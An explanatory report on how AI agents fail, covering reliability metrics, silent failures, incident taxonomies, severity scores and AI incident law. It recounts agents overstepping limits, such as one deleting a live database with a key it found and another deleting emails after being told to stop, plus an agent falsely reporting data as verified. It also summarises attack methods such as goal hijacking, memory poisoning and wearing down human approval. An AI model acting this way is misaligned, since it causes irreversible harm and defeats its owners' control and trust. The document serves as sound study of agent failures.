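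τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, introduced pass^k in 2024 to measure how often an agent completes the same task in all k trials. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts that GPT-4o, a model now long out of date, completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single trial but only 25% in all eight trials. If GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance of success on each task, it would have passed all eight trials on only 1.9% of them, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

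Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this property separately from the average success rate. Their score for outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where *p* is now the share of repeated runs in which the agent completes that task. Imagine two agents that both succeed 60% of the time. Agent A always completes the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, so its consistency score is 1 and its pass^5 is 60%. Agent B has a 60% chance on every task, which gives a score of 0.04 and a pass^5 of about 8%. Agent A is much easier to use safely, because its owner can find out which four tasks to keep from it.

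Princeton researchers ran 15 models five times on each task. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are among the newest. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, a test that requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Outcome consistency was low for every model. Overall reliability, which also includes robustness and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence, improved moderately on τ-bench over two years and barely improved on GAIA.

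The finding of low consistency looks solid. Testing with five runs per task overstates an agent's consistency, since Agent B would score about 0.23 on average instead of 0.04. The researchers also turned off the randomness in models' output where they could, so ordinary use may be even less consistent.

The claim of slow progress needs qualification. A model that used to fail a task every time and now completes it in three runs out of five has become less consistent, even though it completes the task more often. The overall score also includes resistance to faulty tools, where most models had little room to improve because they were already close to the maximum. The study does not cover models released since the middle of 2026.

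Repeated runs of an agent can look alike but differ in ways that matter. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order (a score of 0.87 out of 1) but were less consistent in the details they passed to those tools (0.69). An agent could therefore request "delete record" on every run but sometimes give a different record number.

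One simple way to catch errors is to run a task twice and look for differences. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that, across 8,000 runs, agents that behaved consistently were more often correct, but on hard tasks the relationship reversed for three of the four models. An agent that misunderstands a task the same way every time will pass this check.

### The first mistake in a run

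To find out where runs go wrong, researchers read trajectories, which are complete records of what an agent wrote, what it did and what results it received. Rahman and colleagues counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. The first mistake in a run was most often an error of reasoning or planning. Invalid commands and other faulty actions were more common overall, but most of them followed from an earlier error.

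In 38.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never noticed the first one. When agents did notice, it was usually because of an error message, and they caught it unprompted in only about one run in seven. In 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct, so someone who read only the end would have missed the failure.

An agent can complete its task and still cause damage that the result doesn't show. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, three-quarters of them irreversible.

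In about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. Even when there is a turning point, it may not be the first mistake, because strong agents often repair early errors, as Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing with Insights*. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for the first failure from which the agent never recovered. Across 170 failed runs, this was a misread tool result in 20% to 34% of cases, depending on the setting. In one run, the coordinating agent mistakenly treated a PDF as downloaded and based its plan on it. An automatic diagnosis missed this error and blamed a safety filter that was triggered near the end.

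In systems with several agents, the decisive error often comes early. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 88 failed runs from one public collection and put the error's typical starting point 18% of the way through the run. The error then passed through about five further stages before the failure became visible. Often, one agent generated a false claim and sent it to another, which acted on it.

In 68 of the 95 failed runs in the full study, information that contradicted the error appeared before the failure, but in 60 of those 68 runs no agent acted on it. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they typically changed their next action but kept the false belief, so the problem came back in another form.

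These figures are less certain than those of Rahman and colleagues because a language model did all the annotation. The model placed the error within one step of a human label in 59% of the 88 runs, but the human labels marked the decisive step, which may not be where the error began.

Few people have time to read hundreds of steps, so companies would like to automate the search for mistakes in agent runs. General-purpose models are poor at it so far. The best of six that Rahman and colleagues tested found the first mistake in 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed computer-use runs. The researchers then trained a small model, Scout, for this job, and it did better than the large ones. Letting Scout choose among several attempts at each task raised an agent's success rate on one benchmark from 82% to 90%.

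### What a late discovery costs

An error rate on its own does not show how much harm an agent will do. That also depends on the detection delay:

errors = records per hour × error rate × hours until discovery

An agent that edits 200 records an hour around the clock and gets 1% of them wrong will make about 2 errors if someone notices the problem after an hour, 48 if it takes a day, and 1,440 if it takes 30 days. A better model with an error rate of 0.1% would still make 144 errors in 30 days, three times as many as the worse model makes in a day. A company may therefore gain more from faster detection than from a better model.

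Regular spot checks can shorten the delay. If an employee checks 50 randomly chosen edits a day, the daily chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The formula from the start of the section works well here because random selection makes the checks nearly independent. On average, the employee finds an error after about two and a half days, when the agent has made around 120 errors.

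This assumes the employee recognises an error on sight, which is easy for a missing surname but hard for a wrong date of birth. The count also leaves out whatever other departments have done with the records in the meantime.

### Twenty-two silent failures

*FailureAtlas* (2026) distinguishes loud failures, such as crashes, from silent ones, in which the software reports success but the result is wrong. Silent failures rarely appear in reliability statistics because nothing prompts anyone to record them.

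The most detailed evidence on unnoticed errors comes from a single system. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes his or her own personal assistant, which runs on one Mac, uses several language models, and sends Wu summaries and answers over WhatsApp and Discord. Wu collected every failure between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached the live version, stayed hidden for a time while all automatic indicators looked normal, and ended in a full investigation. Wu sorted the 22 failures by how they had escaped notice.

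| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The operating system or another platform behaved unexpectedly | 1 |
| The code relied on a false assumption, such as where a file was stored | 4 |
| An error message disappeared or lost its cause along the way | 5 |
| The system turned an error or missing information into made-up content | 4 |
| Someone forgot a set-up step, or a diagnostic tool was itself faulty | 8 |

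According to Wu, the failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved notes in a file whose name the system reserved for a health check. From then on, the model answered every message with a code meaning there was nothing to report. Another program removed that code before sending, so the user received no replies.

The made-up content shows how a wrong result can travel. In one case it went through these steps:

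1. A nightly job was collecting findings from about 290 notes. A malformed character in text from the web cut short one of its requests to a language model.
2. The program that handles such requests returned an error message, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function wrote this message to the channel that the next program read as data. That program stored it as if it were a finding from the notes.
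4. A language model, whose task was to find connections between the stored findings, read the error messages and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". There was no such crisis.
5. The system sent the analysis to the user as part of a routine digest.

The most important repair was three characters long and sent log messages to a separate channel.

Errors can also persist in an assistant's memory. In another case, the system saved a technical alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert. It told the user to give a background program access to the whole disk.

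These failures happened despite 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. Many tests rested on the same false assumptions as the code, so they missed the resulting errors. Sixty-seven of the checks ran no code and had reported success for months. Wu discovered this only by breaking something on purpose and seeing a check still pass. In the 60-day case, macOS was blocking backups to an external drive. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, and the system recorded their empty results as normal.

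A person reading the system's output caught about 70% of the failures, for instance because a digest seemed shallow or never arrived. The tests caught almost none, partly because a failure that a test caught at once would not have counted as silent. Wu also reviewed 15 of the failures and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them. Checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of them from happening again.

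Evidence from one system shows that such failures occur in real use and that thousands of tests can miss them, but not how common they are elsewhere. An owner who reads the output less closely than Wu might catch far fewer. Wu and Claude classified the failures together, and no independent reviewer repeated the classification. The collection also omits any failure that was still hidden when it closed. The assistant had been running only since early March, so the longest an error could have gone unnoticed was about three months.

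## How failures are classified

Wu sorted the 22 silent failures by how each had escaped notice, to find out why thousands of tests had missed them. Other people would sort the same failures differently. For example, an engineer looking for the cause of the invented "Hugging Face platform crisis" would classify it as a logging fault. A researcher who follows tasks step by step would classify it by the step where a model turned error messages into an analysis. A designer might care more that the user could not tell where the analysis came from. A risk manager would record the harm, probably a few wasted minutes. A security specialist might record nothing, because nobody had attacked the system.

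Published taxonomies differ in much the same way. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University classify breakdowns between people and agents, while security teams mainly classify methods of attacking an agent. The MAST taxonomy covers failures within teams of agents, and a group at the University of Birmingham records each failure's cause and the step at which it arose. Taxonomies of harm classify consequences without specifying what caused them.

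### Breakdowns between people and agents

Wang and colleagues, the Carnegie Mellon group, built their taxonomy from reported incidents. On 17 June 2026 they took a snapshot of two public repositories, the AI Incident Database (1,505 entries) and AIAAIC (2,249 entries). They searched these for the names of 98 agent products, for entries tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". Removing duplicates left 950 candidates.

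They then read the linked reports and excluded 255 candidates. In 135 of these, the subject was not an agent; in 52, the agent had caused no actual failure or harm; and in 68, the failure had not arisen between the agent and a person. The remaining 695 incidents span the decade to 2026. They define "agent" broadly, so the incidents include failures of chatbots and voice assistants, as well as a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot.

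The researchers screened a random 280 of the 2,775 entries the search had left out and found 23 relevant incidents. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, roughly a quarter of those in the two repositories. The 23 incidents found all fitted the existing failure modes.

To find the modes, two researchers described what had broken down in each of 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped similar descriptions. The team then revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. It split a group when its incidents differed in what the people involved could have done. For example, it separated cases where nobody had time to stop an agent from cases where somebody tried and failed. The twelve resulting modes fall into three stages, which the team adapted from Amershi and colleagues' 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction.

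The last two columns count incidents by the system's autonomy. Low autonomy means a person took part in every contribution the system made. High autonomy means the system took the lead, while people only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or what role it is playing | 63 | 25 |
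| | Unclear provenance | People cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | Users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 19 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 45 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
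| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | A failure is visible, but nobody has a real chance to stop it before it takes effect | 6 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent, or to hand over to a person, does not restore human control | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | The people affected cannot undo the action, correct the result or get a remedy | 22 | 20 |
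| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent's behaviour moves away from its role or from what the user now wants | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission that a user gave for one purpose extends to others | 16 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for emotional support, judgement or tasks they used to manage | 49 | 5 |

The researchers coded 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high. An incident can show several failure modes, so the 695 incidents have 1,142 labels, or about 1.6 each.

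To check the labels, the two researchers independently coded the same 139 incidents. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two coders agree as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.74 for behavioural drift to 0.93 for unclear agent role, and was 0.95 for autonomy. These values are high for judgements of this kind, but the two coders had also helped write the definitions, so the figures don't show that a company's risk team would label an incident the same way.

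### One mode at two levels of autonomy

Every failure mode appears at both levels of autonomy, but usually in a different form. Two intervention failures illustrate this. Replika, a companion chatbot, continued making sexual advances after users rejected them, in some cases more insistently, though users could close the app. An agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, kept deleting the emails of a director of alignment at Meta after she repeatedly told it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone, and by the time she got to her computer and ended the program, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

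The repair needed also depends on the type of failure. Microsoft's Copilot falsely presented a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the answers, but they returned after three days. Fixing that failure meant stopping Copilot from repeating the falsehood, whereas the photographer whose drive Antigravity erased needed the lost files restored.

Some modes also make up very different shares of the two groups. "No timely intervention" appears in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the low-autonomy ones. One of the six low-autonomy cases of this mode was an Apple notification that announced a darts champion before the final had taken place. Unhealthy dependency is more common among the low-autonomy incidents (11%) than the high-autonomy ones (2%). Boundary violation accounts for about 38% of each group. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions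 about how common the modes are in use, because the counts depend on what journalists reported.

All twelve modes occur at both low and high autonomy, which is not very surprising because the researchers defined the modes broadly and developed them from a mixed set of incidents, most of them low-autonomy. They call the result "a property of the taxonomy rather than a claim about agents". If they had started from autonomous agents alone, they might have divided the incidents differently. Most of the high-autonomy incidents also happened in later years, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems.

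Dividing autonomy into only two levels is also rather coarse. A person who approves a plan in advance and one who only reads a summary afterwards both count as high-autonomy users, although only the first could have prevented a failure. Some of the examples are hard to place. The researchers' high-autonomy example of unclear provenance is GitHub Copilot, which suggests code that a programmer can accept or reject. Their low-autonomy examples include an Alexa speaker that played music at full volume at 2 am, while its owner was out, until the police unplugged it.

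The finding is still useful to a company that wants to give an assistant more autonomy. The company can keep its list of failure modes, but it should work out again what each would look like. A boundary violation might be an unwanted change to a photograph if the assistant is a chatbot, or an unwanted purchase if it is an agent with a payment card.

### Methods of attack

Microsoft published its taxonomy in April 2025. Its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, started from failures it had found in the company's own agents. It then refined the list with other Microsoft teams and interviewed outside developers.

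Microsoft's taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures. A security failure is a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, for instance when an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do. A safety failure harms users or society, for instance when a system gives some users worse service than others without being told to. The taxonomy also separates failures that only agents can have, such as failures in messages between agents, from older problems that agents make more likely or more harmful.

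OWASP (2025), a nonprofit organisation for software security, published a list of ten risks that December, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The descriptions below condense the rules that Kumar and colleagues use to apply the list to incidents:

- **Goal hijack:** an attacker's text redirects the agent.
- **Tool misuse:** the agent uses a tool unsafely while staying within its permissions.
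- **Identity and privilege abuse:** someone, or the agent itself, misuses credentials or inherited permissions.
- **Supply chain vulnerabilities:** a plugin, model or other component is hostile, or an attacker has tampered with it.
- **Unexpected code execution:** code runs where it should not have been able to.
- **Memory and context poisoning:** corrupted stored information affects later decisions.
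- **Insecure communication between agents:** an attacker forges, intercepts or alters a message.
- **Cascading failures:** a fault spreads to other agents or workflows.
- **Exploitation of human trust:** a person relies too much on wrong or deceptive output and acts on it.
- **Rogue agents:** an agent behaves harmfully outside its authorised scope.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* is based mainly on expert judgement, with incidents as illustrations. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) give a named example for six of the ten risks and write that the risks are not theoretical. That is true of their example of a rogue agent, the database deleted by Replit's agent. It is less clear for goal hijack, because their example, EchoLeak, is an attack with no known victim.

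In June 2026, after a year of attacks on deployed agents, Microsoft added seven failure modes to its taxonomy. Two of them, supply chain compromise and goal hijacking, are also on OWASP's list. A third, trust escalation between agents, happens when a compromised agent claims a false identity or false permissions and the coordinating agent doesn't check the claim. Session contamination is like memory poisoning, but the attacker plants misleading data early in a single long session. The other three are abuse of the protocols that connect agents to plugins, instructions hidden in what an agent sees on a screen, and disclosure of an agent's tools and instructions.

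The evidence for these additions is more direct than for the 2025 version, which Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes as largely forward-looking. The red team succeeded most consistently at getting past human approval, for example by wearing people down with requests. But Microsoft says only that this happened at "very high frequency" and does not give the number of attempts.

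### Teams of agents and steps in a workflow

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed MAST by reading the trajectories of multi-agent systems. Its 14 failure modes fall into three groups: poor specification or system design, misalignment between agents, and faulty verification or stopping. The modes include repeating a step, failing to ask for clarification and ignoring another agent's input.

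In the systems behind MAST, agents share a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that each keep a private context. Three MAST failure modes, including loss of conversation history, require a shared process, so they do not arise among these agents. Some of the paper's modes, such as "undiscovered capability", have no counterpart in MAST. That mode belongs to a group of problems with how agents find and delegate to each other.

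The Birmingham taxonomy covers both single agents and teams of agents. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) first collected 397 failures from research papers, then extended the taxonomy with 1,196 failures from bug reports, proposed code changes and related discussions in 229 GitHub projects. Most of this material dates from 2025 or earlier, so it describes older agents than those now in use.

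Li and colleagues give each failure one of 65 types, such as "tool misuse". They also record the stage of the task, from the model's training to the final answer, and the ability involved, such as perception, reasoning or carrying out actions. They then record whether the agent ("agentic"), its surroundings ("non-agentic") or both ("mixed") were responsible. For example, a failed tool call is agentic if the agent made up one of the values in the request, and non-agentic if the request was valid but the outside service was down. It may be mixed if the service sent back a garbled reply and the agent used it without checking.

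This separation matters because the agent's surroundings caused a large share of the failures. Of the GitHub failures, 52% were agentic, 47% were non-agentic and under 1% were mixed. About 65% arose while the agent was acting mid-task, and 61% of those were non-agentic. A better model might therefore have prevented fewer than half of these mid-task failures.

According to Li and colleagues, 63% of the GitHub failures belong to types that have no counterpart in MAST. When they inspected 50 failures individually, they judged that 39 didn't fit anywhere in MAST, compared with 33 under the general mapping. The two methods disagreed on 14 of the 50, so the 63% figure is approximate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents, which its makers set out to study.

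### PocketOS under four schemes

The PocketOS deletion, in which an agent working on a test copy used a key it had found to delete the live database, fits most of these schemes. MAST is the exception because it covers multi-agent systems and only one agent was involved, although its category "failing to ask for clarification" describes the agent's conduct well. The Carnegie Mellon researchers chose the first label in the table below, and the other labels are based on each scheme's published definitions.

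| Scheme | Label | What the label reveals | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No timely intervention, and probably boundary violation and overextension of delegated authority | Crane had no chance to stop the deletion | Why the agent chose to delete |
| Li and colleagues | Agentic or mixed failure of reasoning during execution | The request was valid, but the decision behind it was wrong | The harm to car rental firms and their customers |
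| OWASP | Identity and privilege abuse, and rogue agent | A key for managing domains could also delete storage | The backups in the same volume |
| Microsoft | Security or safety failure, and none of the seven newer modes | An agent can cause a security failure without an attacker | The missing delay before deletion |

Several of these labels are debatable. Li and colleagues call avoidable behaviour by the agent "agentic" and reserve "mixed" for cases where both sides materially contributed. The agent could have checked which environment the volume belonged to, but Railway's software also deleted the volume immediately, so Crane and Railway's argument about blame affects the choice of label.

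The PocketOS failure is easier to classify by the ability involved. It was a failure of reasoning, because Li and colleagues separate decisions from the actions that carry them out, and the agent's request carried out its decision exactly. This puts it outside the largest group of GitHub failures.

Under OWASP's scheme, tool misuse might also apply. Kumar and colleagues use that label only when an agent stays within its privileges. The token allowed the deletion, but Crane had never given the agent the token, so the label fits only if the token, rather than the task, defines the agent's privileges. An agent can be classed as a "rogue agent" without bad intent, because the rule requires only harmful behaviour outside the authorised scope.

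The incident fits both of Microsoft's main categories. The loss of the database looks like a security failure because the data became unavailable, and the trouble this caused for people collecting cars looks like a safety failure. None of the seven newer failure modes applies, because six describe attacker actions and the seventh concerns an agent that reveals how it works.

The labels also indicate very little about severity. Railway recovered the data after two days, but every label in the table would be the same if it had taken five minutes. If Railway had never recovered the data, only the Carnegie Mellon scheme would clearly need another label, "no effective repair".

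### Overlapping categories

The PocketOS incident gets two or three labels under some schemes. Multiple labels are common: Kumar and colleagues assigned 964 OWASP codes to 451 incident records, and 350 of those records received more than one. A critic could reasonably object that putting one event under three headings describes it without classifying it.

Wang and colleagues deliberately allow overlap, so their coders assigned every failure mode that the reports supported, using written criteria to tell similar modes apart. This suits prevention, because one incident can contain several breakdowns that need different remedies. At PocketOS, a narrower token would have addressed the overextended authority, and a delay would have given Crane time to intervene. Kumar and colleagues use the OWASP codes as a search index and warn against treating the counts as a measure of risk.

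Overlap becomes a problem if a company ranks its risks by counting labels, because an incident with three labels counts three times. Li and colleagues avoid this by giving each failure one primary type, stage and ability. They choose the stage where the evidence shows the defect entered or, if the evidence doesn't show this, the stage where the defect first became visible.

But coders then have to agree on what was primary. In an early trial by Li and colleagues, kappa was only 0.3 to 0.4. After they tightened the rules, kappa between two human annotators ranged from 0.61 to 0.79. That is somewhat lower than at Carnegie Mellon, but the comparison is rough because Li's annotators had 65 types to choose from.

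### What the sources leave out

A taxonomy can also miss failures that its sources weren't looking for. Microsoft's seven additions are mostly attacks, as one would expect from a red team, which looks for ways to attack a system. A company that tested its agents only against those seven would learn little about accidental deletions. Kumar and colleagues found 92 incidents in which an AI system failed without any attacker, and 87 of them did real harm. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely used security test, involve an attacker.

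Microsoft keeps revising its classification, and says its red team's work confirmed some of the predictions from 2025, disproved others and found failures nobody had expected. This is a good response to the criticism that the first version was speculative, but it does not address accidents, which another year of attacks may not reveal either. OWASP's broad expert review probably helps more with accidents, which its list can include under tool misuse, cascading failures and rogue agents.

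Press reports have different gaps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their incidents may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and rarely include failures that companies catch internally. Their check of 280 further entries found no new modes, but those entries came from the same two repositories, so the check did not cover failures that never became public. Even the "failure goes undetected" category contains only errors that somebody eventually detected, and Wu's silent failures would probably never have made the news.

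Papers that classify failures can also make mistakes when summarising the original reports. Wang and colleagues write that Lovable's inverted access check shipped in more than 170 applications. They seem to have combined Palmer's count of 170 faulty applications with the inverted check that Khan found in one. "Failure goes undetected" is the right label for both findings, so the mistake doesn't affect the taxonomy, but it could mislead readers about how widespread the inverted check was.

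Li and colleagues applied one scheme to failure records from GitHub and from research papers, and the results differed greatly by source. Failures of outside services and tools made up 26% of the GitHub records but 3% of those from papers. Planning failures made up under 1% of the GitHub records but 8% of those from papers. One likely reason is that a service outage produces an error message that a programmer can paste into a bug report, while a poor plan may leave no obvious trace.

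They reply that their figures describe the failures visible in each source, and that they cannot tell an unreported failure from one that never happened. The main contrast remained when they excluded the ten largest software projects and when they used only empirical studies of language-model agents, so a few unusual sources do not explain it. They also tested the finished scheme on 69 failures from newer papers, and 68 fitted an existing type. This is good evidence that the types cover what researchers write about, but the test included no new failures from GitHub.

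The Carnegie Mellon researchers note that none of their 695 incidents involved agents acting for people with conflicting interests, such as a buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's. They consider this the situation most likely to require a thirteenth failure mode.

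## How severity is scored

A taxonomy can help an engineer classify the PocketOS failure, but not decide whether to deal with it before a chatbot's false promises. Organisations use severity scales to make that decision. Some scales grade the harm an incident caused, while others estimate the risk of a failure that may never happen. Laws set a single threshold and require companies to report any failure above it. The same failure can rank near the top on one of these measures and near the bottom on another.

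### Levels of harm

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* grades the cases in the AI Incident Database on five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Each case gets a separate grade for each of 13 categories of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. Ten of the categories are based on Hoffmann and Frase's framework. The tracker later added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation. Hoffmann and Frase left severity to a later version of their framework, so the tracker uses its own levels.

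A language model assigns the grades, because the database is too large for people to grade by hand. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how this works:

1. The model reads all the reports about an incident, summarises them and lists the harms they mention, by category.
2. A second request gives the model only this list and asks how severe each harm was.

Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original reports had led the model to misclassify incidents, but the second step cannot recover a harm that the first step missed. Spot checks in 2025 suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two levels in about 20% of incidents, a large gap on a five-level scale.

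It is hard to say what the right grade would have been, since people disagree too. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently graded ten incidents in the original ten categories. Their agreement was 0.31, conventionally called "fair", on a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, if nearly all the grades are the same. That may have happened here, because most incidents do no harm in most categories.

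The reviewers then settled their differences, and the researchers compared eight models with the agreed grades. Several models matched or exceeded 0.31. This is a low bar, and the comparison slightly favours the models because two people's agreed grades should contain fewer mistakes than either person's first grades. Haiku 4.5 had one of the three highest scores, but it was the least consistent of the eight when classifying the same incident three times, averaging 69% across all the classifications in the study. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94%. The pilot did not cover the three newer categories.

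The grades are probably good enough for finding the serious cases among thousands of entries. But a single grade is weak evidence of an incident's severity, and a one-level difference between two incidents may not reflect a real difference.

### Severity times occurrence times detection

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method, which the US military introduced in the late 1940s and which makers of cars and medical devices still use. A team lists every way in which a product could fail and gives each failure three ranks from 1 to 10. The product of the ranks is the risk priority number:

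RPN = S × O × D

S is severity, O is how often the failure occurs, and D is how hard it is to detect, so a failure that existing checks would almost never catch gets a D of 10. The team works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

The invented support system from the first section gives a wrong answer that costs $40 once in 100 tasks and causes a $5 million deletion once in 10 million. These failures could be scored on a scale where severity 1 means a loss below $10 and each higher level covers losses ten times as large. Occurrence 10 would mean that the failure happens on every task, and each lower level would mean that it happens a tenth as often.

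| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 2 | 8 | 9 | 144 |
| Deletion of company data | 7 | 3 | 10 | 210 |

The deletion ranks higher. But suppose another team starts its severity scale at one cent instead of ten dollars. Every loss moves up three levels, so the wrong answer gets a 5 and the deletion a 10. The wrong answer's RPN is now 360 and the deletion's is 300, so the wrong answer ranks first even though the failures haven't changed.

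This happens because the ranks only put failures in order. On the first team's scale, a severity of 5 means a loss below $100,000 and a severity of 10 means a loss of at least a billion dollars, yet going from 5 to 10 only doubles the RPN. On a scale where each level means a factor of ten, the team should *add* the ranks for severity and occurrence, because the ranks work like exponents and adding exponents multiplies the quantities. Both failures then score 10, which fits their similar expected losses of 40 and 50 cents per task. Moving the start of the scale adds three to both sums and doesn't change their order. Most FMEA scales don't have such regular steps, so even the sum has no clear meaning.

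The detection rank causes a different problem for agents. In a factory, it measures the chance of catching a defect before the product reaches a customer. By that definition, a deletion that runs immediately gets a 10, even if the owner notices within minutes. A team that defines detection as the time until somebody notices would give it a 2, which would lower the deletion's RPN from 210 to 42.

In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the risk priority number (RPN) in their joint handbook with a table of priorities that gives the most weight to severity. The rest of the method is still useful because it makes a team list every failure it can think of, including those that have never happened.

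### A vulnerability score for agents

Security teams already grade software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). OWASP is developing an extension for agents called AIVSS, on the theory that a flaw does more damage in a system that can plan and use tools. Version 0.8, from March 2026, calculates the score as

AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

B is the flaw's CVSS score. F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, access to tools, control through ordinary language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changeable identity, work with other agents, and self-modification. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 without effective safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

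One of OWASP's examples is an agent that keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session and reuses them. The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.7, and the factors add up to 8. With the default values of 0.97 for T and 1 for M, the score is 8.7 + 1.3 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 9.7, which counts as critical.

Autonomy carries no more weight than any other factor. If a person had to approve every action of this agent, its autonomy factor would fall from 1 to 0, but its score would only fall from 9.7 to 9.6. That seems far too little, given that OWASP's guide lists autonomy among the high-impact factors for six of its ten core risks. An assessor could also count the approval step as a safeguard, and if it qualified as strong, the score would fall to about 6.4, or medium. The effect of human approval therefore depends almost entirely on how the assessor rates it under M. OWASP says that the value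 of 0.67 is provisional, that the framework's designers set it by consensus, and that it will be adjusted as organisations report their experience.

The formula has the opposite weakness for minor flaws. In another of OWASP's examples, the agent around a flaw raises its score from a CVSS rating of 2.1 to 7.1, which is high. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw. That is sensible, but a company whose agent has a hundred small flaws would still get a hundred high scores for one underlying problem.

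OWASP advises against averaging the scores and tells users to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal, since both are critical. It considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because it crosses from medium to high. It is hard to see why that difference matters when the inputs are ten rough judgements made in steps of 0.5.

### Legal thresholds

The EU AI Act calls an incident serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

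- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadlines range from two to fifteen days, depending on the type of incident, according to Jones Walker (2025). Read literally, the Act's definition of a serious incident would cover even a small breach of someone's rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that the Commission's draft counts such breaches only if they are significant and large-scale.

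It is unclear whether anyone has to report under Article 73 in December 2026. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment doesn't change the dates of obligations it doesn't mention. So the reporting duty seems to have taken effect before the rules that determine which systems it covers.

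Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Under the amendment, the AI Office also supervises AI systems that run on their provider's own general-purpose model, and it will receive some serious incident reports directly (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

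California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies only to developers of frontier models, the most powerful ones. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the law's four categories of incident require harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but it applies only when a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

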